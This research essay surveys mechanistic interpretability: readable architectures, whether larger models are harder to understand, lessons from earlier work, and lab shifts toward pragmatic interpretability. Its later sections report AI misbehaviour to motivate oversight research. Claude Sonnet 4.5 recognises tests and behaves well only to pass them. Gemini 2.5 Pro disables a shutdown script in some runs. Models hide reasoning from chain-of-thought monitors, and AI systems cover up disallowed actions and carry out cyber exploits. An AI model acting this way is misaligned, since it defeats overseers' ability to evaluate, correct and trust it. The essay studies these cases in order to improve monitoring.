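In Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, each connection carries an adjustable curve instead of a single weight. Researchers can plot these curves and sometimes replace them with formulas, which has helped them rediscover known physics equations. According to Barez and colleagues, these networks cost more to train than standard ones, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

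Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, want designs in which each part of a network interacts with few others. They cite a training method that penalises connections between distant neurons. It made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance on small tasks. They also propose chips with slower communication between parts and more capable individual units, which would force developers to keep computations local. They argue for these chips by analogy with models that do well on small datasets, and they expect such designs to be competitive only on datasets of that kind.

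Another approach is to choose the concepts before training and make each prediction pass through units that represent them. For instance, a model for reading X-rays might first have to score features that radiologists already use. How readable such a model is depends on how complete its list of concepts is. A language model would need a very long list, and any information the list didn't cover would either be lost or pass through unlabeled units.

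### Do readable models have to perform worse?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-chosen variables. She reasoned that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that some of them are likely to be simple. One of her examples, which uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used in American courts.

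Seet and colleagues describe a similar pattern for tables of data. Additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results, remain competitive with neural networks, especially when there is little data. Combinations of decision trees that correct one another's errors usually beat neural networks. But many trees are harder to follow than one, so even here the best performance may require giving up some readability.

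Language is a much less favourable case than tabular data. The columns of a table have names and often matter separately, but the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. An additive model can include pairs of variables, and a table with 20 columns has only 190 pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion, even before word order is considered. Neural networks avoid listing these combinations by learning internal features, but researchers then struggle to read those features.

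Rudin's general reason could still apply to language models. Elhage and colleagues similarly conjectured that many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse-engineer. SoLU at first looked like an example, but the hidden features cast doubt on it. The weight-sparse models and the sparse transformer improved readability more, but they needed more computation or more neurons to match dense models. None of these experiments rules out an efficient and readable language model, but they give little reason to think Rudin's results on tabular data extend to language.

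The models in the language experiments are also readable in a weaker sense. A judge can follow all of Rudin's rules and check them against a defendant's record, while researchers who have explained the quotation-mark circuit know how a model makes one small choice.

### Inefficient designs and missing support

A more readable design may need more computation on any machine, or it may be at a disadvantage because existing chips and software suit competing designs better, which Hooker calls the hardware lottery. A temporary subsidy can help with missing hardware and software support, but it can't remove computation that the design itself requires.

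The sparse transformer illustrates both. The table compares the number of multiplications per token in one of its feed-forward layers with the number in the dense model that performs equally well.

| Layer | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Dense, 1,024 neurons | 524,288 |
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons, multiplying by the zeros | 4,194,304 |
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons, skipping the zeros | 2,099,200 |

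A program that ignores the sparsity does eight times as much computation as the dense layer. Skipping the inactive neurons reduces this only to four times, because the program still has to compute all 8,192 responses to find the eight strongest. Better software could therefore halve the computation, but the remaining factor of four comes from the design. A router that predicted which neurons to compute, like those in mixture-of-experts models, might reduce it further, but researchers would then have to check that the neurons stayed readable.

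Missing support is a bigger problem for weight-sparse models, because most of their work on ordinary chips is multiplying by zero. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other circuits, which can skip zeros. Based on these peak speeds alone, skipping zeros would be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, probably because the chip loses time fetching scattered weights.

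Gao and colleagues doubt that special chips would make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones. A chip for dense networks moves numbers in regular blocks. A chip for sparse networks needs wiring that can send any weight to any place, and this wiring takes up room that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Their training method also requires extra computation because it calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero. They consider the software problems solvable and the hardware disadvantage permanent, but their view of the hardware rests on an engineering argument that they did not test on a chip built for sparse networks.

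Once Elhage and colleagues added normalisation, SoLU had neither problem, since it ran on ordinary chips at almost full speed. Doubts about how much it really revealed better explain any reluctance to adopt it.

For weight-sparse models, researchers could start by training a sparse and a dense model to the same performance, then counting the multiplications by nonzero weights that each needs to run. If the sparse model needed no more than the dense one, any extra computing resources it used would be due mainly to hardware and software that handle zeros inefficiently. If it needed ten times as many multiplications, at least a tenfold increase would be due to the design or to how researchers currently train it.

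Giving both designs the same budget for finding good training settings would help separate those last two causes. Engineers have had years to tune dense transformers. Gao and colleagues report that their method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, so better training might produce the same ability with fewer weights.

Engineers could test the hardware explanation by running the trained sparse models on a chip built to skip zeros, or on a detailed simulation of one, and comparing their speed with that of dense models on a chip of the same area and power built for dense computation. If the sparse models came close, the prediction by Gao and colleagues would be wrong, and investment in chips could greatly reduce the cost of switching. If they were still far slower, better chips alone would not make the design competitive.

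## Experiments on whether larger models are harder to understand

Most models that companies deploy are far larger than the ones researchers used to develop interpretability tools. If a tool works on a research model but fails on a commercial one, the difference in size may be the reason. Each part of a larger network might be harder to read, or the parts might be about as readable but too numerous to examine.

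### Finding a circuit in a model with 70 billion weights

By 2023, researchers had worked out circuits mainly in small language models, such as the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind transformer about 600 times that size. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, which requires recognising the right answer and then giving the letter printed beside it. They examined only the second step.

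The residual stream is a running sum, so the model's score for each letter is, apart from a rescaling, a sum of separate contributions. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component directly favours the right letter over the average of the four. If a head adds 3 to the score for A and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5, so its net effect in favour of A is 1.5. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward layers, and 45 of these 5,200 components supplied 80% of the positive effect. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of those 45 from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

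The most interesting of the 45 were heads that attend to the right letter and copy it into the answer. They use information that an earlier head moves from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the letter-copying heads use a general feature meaning "nth item in a list". A version of the heads reduced to three directions worked as well as the original on ordinary questions, and it still worked when semicolons replaced the line breaks. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, it closed only a third to half of the gap in performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads did not seem to contribute.

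The tools located the important components in a very large model, but the account of what those components respond to was only partly right. It is hard to attribute this to size, because there was no smaller model that could do the task to compare. The Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing, while the large model scored 68%. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only in the large model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text. If they are right, someone could train a small model on more such questions and look for the same heads in it.

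### One behaviour, many internal solutions

Explanations of single components can also go wrong in tiny networks. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where, for example, only "]" can close "[". A programmer would keep a list of open brackets and cross each one off as it closes. An attention head that worked this way would attend to the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

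Wen and colleagues proved that a network can solve the task in many other ways. A completed pair such as "( )" makes no difference to which bracket must close next, so in a network that handles strings of any length the contributions of its two brackets have to cancel. Reduced to single numbers, the condition is

w(open) · v(open) + w(close) · v(close) = 0

where w is the attention a bracket receives and v is what it contributes. Attention of 0.1 and 0.4 satisfies the condition if the contributions are 4 and −1. Equal attention of 0.25 satisfies it if they are 2 and −2. The head can even spread its attention evenly over every bracket in the string, and a researcher looking at the attention pattern alone would see nothing that resembles bracket matching.

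Training does not steer networks towards the readable solution either. The trained models were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns varied with the random starting weights. The patterns from two runs differed by an average of 2.20, on a measure where purely random patterns differ by 2.85. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to a simple form, the solutions became much more alike, and the difference fell to 0.24.

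In a further theorem, Wen and colleagues showed that setting different weights to zero in a large random network can make it imitate either of two transformers that do different things, while one chosen weight matrix stays identical. Nobody could tell the two resulting networks apart by inspecting that matrix.

Wen and colleagues point out that these results do not count against methods that trace how several components work together. Lieberum and colleagues had tested their 45 components by intervening on them, which is safer than reading attention patterns. Larger networks allow more solutions, but two layers are enough for the problem to arise, so working on small models does not avoid it.

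### Single units in larger vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured readability directly in models of different sizes. They sampled 767 units from nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt model with 89 million. Online workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit.

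Workers chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks were no easier to understand when they were larger or when they were trained on 400 million images instead of 1 million. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, though most differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable.

A score of 80% overstates how well people understood a unit, because the two test images came from the extremes of what the unit responds to. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, scores fell sharply. People had understood what activates a unit most strongly, but little about the rest of its behaviour.

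The workers also did the task with synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Researchers had developed that technique mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each network, and GoogLeNet was still among the best. Its lead nearly disappeared with natural photographs, which need no such tuning. Some of the lead may come from how much GoogLeNet has been studied, as people who favour a settled architecture would predict.

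GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, the network Olah cited when he conjectured that readability improves as models approach human ability. Readability did not improve with accuracy across these nine models, whose accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. They did not include AlexNet, the weaker network in Olah's comparison, so the improvement he described may occur among weaker models than these. In the standard language models tested alongside SoLU, the share of readable neurons also barely changed with size.

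But individual neurons are a poor guide to a model's interpretability if networks store features across many neurons. The features could become easier to interpret as models grow, even if the individual neurons don't.

### Features in a commercial model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use. Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on anything much larger than Anthropic's earlier one-layer transformer.

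The method worked well enough to find features that studying individual neurons would have missed. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. One feature responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team forced this feature to a high value, Sonnet reported an error in a program that had none.

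The features in the one-layer model were much shallower, such as one that predicted common nouns in a passage about biology. This contrast fits the rising part of Olah's curve better than any result from the vision experiments. But the comparison is informal, because Templeton and colleagues selected many of the features they displayed and did not apply the same method to smaller versions of Sonnet.

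Coverage was a much bigger problem than clarity. The team trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs tended to be those mentioned rarely. Roughly, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if it appeared more than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would then need about a billion working features, some 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues expected the training data to grow in proportion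 to the number of features. Computation grows with the product of the two, so if they are right, finding a feature for such a concept would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation, unless the method became more efficient.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" concluded that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model had, and called this untenable without better algorithms. A concept without its own feature may still be detectable, since the model may express it through a combination of other features. Still, the gaps are awkward for safety, because the behavior auditors most want to find may also be rare in the training text, and therefore less likely to have its own feature.

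Templeton and colleagues suspected that features are spread over several layers even in fairly small models, and they expected this problem to get worse with size. The spreading occurs because often nothing in training pushes a feature into one particular layer. A dictionary fitted to one layer cannot properly separate features that later layers partly represent.

Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size, for safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot plot difficulty against model size for these results. This particular gap in the evidence does come from Sonnet being a commercial product.

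### Tracing the steps to an answer

A list of features does not explain how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues took a first step toward such an explanation using the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". For each active feature, they estimated how much switching it off would change how likely Sonnet was to continue with "sad" rather than "happy". The features with the two largest estimated effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of switching the features off.

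In March 2025 Anthropic extended the idea to attribution graphs, which, as Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explains, trace the chain of intermediate steps between a prompt and the response. The graphs depend on an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes what it adds. A dictionary fitted separately to each layer tends to rediscover the same feature again and again, and the graph fills up with duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature found at one layer help to explain the feed-forward output of later layers as well:

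output(m) ≈ sum over ℓ ≤ m of D(ℓ→m) · z(ℓ)

Here z(ℓ) lists the features active at layer ℓ, and D(ℓ→m) converts them into their contribution to the output at layer m. This partly solves the smearing problem, because a feature spread over several layers can still count once.

The team applied the method to another commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found, for example, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. They also reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlighted were successes.

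The tool's developers informally estimated that figure for prompts they chose themselves. If it held for an auditor with 1,000 suspicious answers, about 750 would still lack a satisfying explanation. There is no comparable figure for a small model, so the failures may be due more to the method than to Haiku's size. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt, and the model may process a slightly different prompt differently, as Chinchilla seems to have done when numbers replaced letters.

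### Using AI systems to do the reading

People cannot read features at this scale. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 12 million working features in Sonnet's largest dictionary, which covers only one layer, would cost about $43 million.

Templeton and colleagues gave much of this work to another language model, Claude 3 Opus. It described and scored features much as GPT-4o-mini did for the sparse transformer's neurons, and it also judged how well samples of text matched a description. By its ratings, randomly chosen features were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. The team also noticed that newer models rated text more accurately than earlier ones had. Progress in AI therefore improves the models that do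 the interpreting as well as enlarging the models being interpreted, which offsets some of the effect of size.

The automated ratings were much better at testing for false positives than for misses. Opus could check that the Golden Gate Bridge was in the text whenever the corresponding feature was strongly active. Checking that the feature was active whenever the bridge was in the text was harder, because the team had no unbiased way to generate all the relevant text. The second check is the important one for an alarm meant to detect deception.

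By 2026, automating interpretability had become its own research programme. Barez and colleagues list it among six orientations in the field, alongside work in which models interpret themselves. They also discuss a method that fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words, guardrails for automated interpretability, and ways of validating what models report about themselves. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) worked on automating the reading of attribution graphs, which is slow to do by hand. Automation saves labour, but researchers then rely on a second model whose internals they understand no better than the first's. They need to test its descriptions by intervention, as they would a person's.

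### How much of the difficulty comes from size

Model size explains the amount of interpretability work much better than it explains why any one part of a network is hard to understand. Sonnet holds far more concepts than any dictionary has captured, and the computation needed to find the rare ones rises steeply. But individual units were about equally readable across a thirteenfold range of model sizes, and even two-layer networks produced misleading attention patterns. Design also mattered more than size in the comparison of models with and without grouped-query attention. None of these experiments covers the whole range from small research models to today's largest, so readability could still decline in the largest models, as Olah expected it to beyond human ability.

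Better tools have partly kept up with model size. Within two years, researchers went from locating components in Chinchilla to tracing some of the answers given by a deployed product. Someone with a narrow question about a large model has a fair chance of learning something useful, but a complete explanation is less likely. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described methods for understanding models as lagging behind capabilities, and warned that the gap risks widening as models grow.

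Deployment could make interpretability harder if revenue from today's models funds larger ones. But it also gives companies a reason to serve the smallest model that meets a customer's needs, because they pay for computation every time a customer uses a model.

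## What past research on widely used models left behind

Interpretability research has already been through one large change of architecture. Around 2020, much of its best-known work dealt with convolutional networks that recognise images, and most of it now deals with transformers that write text. Models also grew over this period and the field gained people and money, so the effect of the new architecture is hard to isolate. But the change still shows which parts of the earlier work researchers kept using.

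### From image networks to transformers

Researchers studied the internals of neural networks before the transformer existed. Barez and colleagues begin their history of modern work in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined the image network AlexNet and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Over the next two years, other researchers found single neurons in recurrent text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

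A decade later, Gao and colleagues traced how a sparse transformer closes quotation marks and brackets. They had to find a new answer to the same question, because a recurrent network must store in its state that a quotation is open, whereas their transformer uses an attention head to find the opening mark earlier in the text.

The Circuits programme started in 2020 with *Zoom In*, an article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues about the image network InceptionV1. They argued that a network consists of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms, which researchers could work out by following the connections.

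This approach carried over to transformers, partly because some of the same researchers went on to study them. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its work, began in December 2021 with a mathematical framework for reverse-engineering transformers. The paper on induction heads followed three months later. Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked on the first Circuits article, also worked on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

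The specific circuits found in InceptionV1, such as the one that recognises a dog's head, do not help explain a model trained only on text. The technique of generating synthetic images also did not transfer easily to text, because it works by changing pixels a little at a time, and words can't be changed in such small steps.

Interpreting single neurons also worked poorly at first. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer transformer for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which came from research on sparse coding that Barez and colleagues trace back to the 1990s, not from the Circuits work on images.

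In the simple model of carry-over, t was close to 0 for the circuits in InceptionV1 and much higher for the general approach. The research was therefore of little lasting use as a catalogue of circuits, but fairly useful for learning how to study networks.

### A lesson that may have been wrong

Mistakes in early work can also carry over into later research. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons that detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. This became the original example of superposition, which became the main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

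In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that they misread the circuit. No later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. He also thinks the field's most famous confusing neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape that they share.

Cammarata blames much of the confusion about InceptionV1 on its design. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable.

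If he is right, the first researchers mistook the faults of one early design for a general property of neural networks, and the field spent years building tools for a problem that mostly wasn't there. This supports waiting for a mature architecture. The changes that made the network readable were meant to help it learn better, and grouped-query attention may likewise have simplified circuits by accident.

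Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that, of the units he examined in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many functions that seem unrelated developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

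*I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata changed the model, the tools and the standard for success together, and he acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as a single thing. A determined reader can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a better test is whether a description predicts what else will activate the neuron. There is also support for superposition beyond InceptionV1, from toy networks in which Anthropic's researchers could watch it arise. The essay is informal, and Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, but he is also arguing against a theory he helped propose.

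### BERT, GPT-2 and the models people could open

Adoption drew researchers to the transformer. When Elhage and colleagues began to reverse-engineer transformers in 2021, they wrote that these models were "gaining increasingly broad real-world use" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*), and named GPT-3, Codex and LaMDA as examples. But they did their detailed work on tiny transformers that they had trained themselves, rather than on these commercial models.

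BERT was widely used, and researchers could easily obtain it because Google published its weights in 2018. Many researchers had already trained probes on older networks to see whether the activations revealed properties such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length, and they could do the same with BERT. They also plotted its attention patterns. By 2020, when Anna Rogers and colleagues reviewed this literature, known as BERTology, it included more than 150 studies.

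Few people now need to know what a particular layer of BERT encodes. The disputes about method remain more useful because their warnings against reading too much into probes and attention patterns still apply to today's language models. These warnings did not prevent every later mistake, though. In 2023, Wen and colleagues were still showing how attention patterns can mislead.

Researchers kept studying GPT-2 for even longer. OpenAI released it in 2019, and in 2023, when it was far behind commercial models, researchers published the circuit that its smallest version uses to complete the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Others then compared their own methods on the same circuit, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied the same task in Mamba. Researchers also developed shared software. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda began in 2022, gives the internal parts of GPT-2 and dozens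 of other open models the same names, so a researcher can run one experiment on several of them with few changes.

The Jacobian lens is a recent example of this sharing. Anthropic's researchers developed it to read out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. It estimates how small changes in the activations would affect the output and averages the estimates over many positions in a text, but some positions give very noisy estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate lens to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. They released the code and the fitted lenses, and put a demonstration for a Qwen model on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals. Anyone who used the old lens can substitute the new one.

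The improved lens also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that needed fixes before it worked on Mamba. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers, and eleven years later other researchers use it to interpret language models.

This pattern suggests that adoption makes an architecture easier to interpret, but openness and small size could also explain it. BERT, GPT-2 and the Qwen models are open and small enough for a university to run. GPT-3 was far more important commercially than GPT-2, but outsiders could not look for circuits in it because OpenAI kept its weights private. Still, if only openness and size mattered, researchers should have studied small open models of every architecture about equally. Mamba's weights are also public, yet nearly all the mechanistic work that Sharkey and colleagues reviewed dealt with older designs.

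Most likely, adoption attracts researchers to an architecture, and openness then determines which of its models they study. Habit also matters, because a model with a known circuit, working software and earlier results for comparison is a convenient place to test the next idea, even if nobody uses it as a product any more. This convenience can also keep researchers focused on a model that no longer resembles the ones in use.

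### Google DeepMind's change of course

By late 2025, some leading researchers thought this had happened. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team proposed to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, and to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems.

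In their proposal, Nanda and colleagues exclude GPT-2 Small and toy models from the settings they consider "robustly useful". They think these models are so far from frontier models that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. Such projects can still be worthwhile, they say, but need a more convincing reason. They write that much of the field's work "doesn't transfer well", and suggest prioritising topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Their example is superposition, an idea that Cammarata now disputes.

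The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers had made the autoencoders rebuild a model's activations more accurately, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, and this proved mostly false. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, they got better results by collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.

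The main success that Nanda and colleagues cite came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% figure was clearly too low, but 8% isn't necessarily how often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness.

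This benefit for oversight came from steering, one of the simplest methods available. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them. Nanda (2025) drew the same lesson from the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Steering is also one of the methods that Paulo and colleagues had applied to recurrent models with some success. The early work that has proved useful so far is therefore largely the work that depends least on the architecture.

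Sometimes the team didn't need access to the model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

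Nanda and colleagues credit the earlier work with useful applications, although these rest on a very incomplete understanding of the models. They say it also gave researchers skills that apply to other safety problems. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models if they arrive soon. On that assumption, studying today's frontier models is worthwhile, even though most findings about older models are no longer useful.

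### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models at levels of description other than their smallest components.

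Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what current models do than with the failure of earlier methods. One is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants tools that monitor the activations directly. If the trend continues, the low-effort approach of reading the text, which worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, will work less often.

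Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. Investigators then need to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has put considerable effort into answering them.

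These reasons suggest that deployment can affect decoding without changing the model's weights. Models in use cause incidents, and researchers who might have worked on a complete explanation of the model investigate those instead. The company probably learns more about the behaviour that matters most at the moment, but moves more slowly towards full understanding. A model confined to a laboratory could cause some of the same problems, so wide use only partly explains the slower progress.

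Anthropic also still does basic research. The update includes work on model cognition and on how training generalises. In *Circuits Updates* in June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reported developing a new kind of sparse autoencoder in the company's fellowship programme and described the tool as valuable. The shift is also compatible with Amodei's goal for 2027, since a team could reliably detect most problems in a model without understanding all of it.

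Two leading laboratories have now moved in the same direction, but not independently. Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the motivating example in DeepMind's post, and he commented on a draft. Nanda and colleagues thank him for having made many of the same points before they did. They also say that his team, unlike theirs, tends to explore an interesting behaviour freely until it understands what is going on, and uses an objective task as a final check rather than as a guide along the way.

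### The case for aiming at full understanding

Some researchers think the laboratories are giving up too soon. One reader of DeepMind's post objected, much as Ngo had to Segerie, that nobody can plan a breakthrough around its uses. The reader doubted that Newton or Darwin would have got far by considering only plans likely to work within ten years.

Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the largest advances, and report that members of their team disagree with each other about how much of it to do. But they think it already gets more than its share of effort, because researchers find it the most appealing. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks and then deciding whether to continue.

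Research on transformers, the dominant architecture, has had some unexpected benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recounts that the discovery of induction heads in transformers helped researchers design better state-space models, the family of recurrent designs that includes Mamba. The finding carried over to rival architectures, but it made models more capable and did nothing directly for the people who oversee them.

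Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer makes the neighbouring ones easier to find. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so he thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter for safety. "Deception" may be too vague a label for what a model does when it deceives, and researchers who search only for that concept might miss the real components. If this is correct, going straight for the urgent problems could make them take longer to solve. Cammarata suggests that explaining whole networks might be most of what the field needs, but he calls this idea highly speculative.

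The field has been this hopeful before. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide, describes the excitement in 2023, when sparse autoencoders first produced clear features. Within two years, different teams had reported different features for the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text that seemed unrelated. Interpretability researchers have been less enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay than enthusiasts outside the field, according to a remark quoted in *I Can See Everything*. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a more hopeful commentary, also acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, and cites Olah's earlier warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

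Some of the newer, more practical tools, which translate activations into written descriptions, have difficulties too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the model writing the description may invent the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor. Such a tool could do well on a proxy task and still mislead people in an investigation.

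In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire says it believes full understanding is achievable, and treats the dispute as one about whether it can arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use. Its evidence comes from open models. According to testingthewaters's summary of one Goodfire study, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A network that relies on so few neurons at a time should be easier to explain. But outsiders cannot check whether the leading commercial models also do this, because the companies do not publish their architectures. testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to apply directly to those models, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become the norm.

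## How the architecture of deployed models has changed

The case for acting early depends on architectures staying fixed once they are widely deployed. Technical reports from AI companies allow a partial test of this, since many list a model's parts in detail. They give far more detail about open-weight models than about closed ones. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI described the model as a transformer but withheld its size and almost everything else about its architecture.

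### What has lasted since 2017

The original transformer translated sentences, using an encoder to process the source text and a decoder to generate the translation. Its largest version had 213 million weights. Most later language models kept only the decoder. Developers also moved normalization to an earlier point in each layer, changed how the model represents word order, and replaced the activation function in the feed-forward part. Meta's first Llama models, released in February 2023, combined these changes, and many open models have since used a similar design.

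The basic architecture has stayed the same. In nearly all the leading models whose designs are public, layers still read from a residual stream and add to it, at least some layers use attention, and the model still generates one token at a time. Interpretability researchers have benefited from this stability.

### Cheaper attention, experts and recurrent layers

Below that level, developers have changed a great deal, and mostly to save money. When a model writes a token, its attention heads look back at the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token and head. The amount it stores per token is

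2 × layers × heads with their own lists × numbers per head

The largest Llama 2 model, from July 2023, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. If every head had its own pair of lists, and each list held 128 numbers per token, the server would store about 1.3 million numbers per token, or 10.7 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens at two bytes per number. Meta used grouped-query attention, in which eight heads share a pair of lists, to cut the total to 1.3 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek compressed the lists instead, and reported in May 2024 that DeepSeek-V2 needed 93.3% less memory for them than its previous model. In Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, five of every six layers look back over only the last 1,024 tokens.

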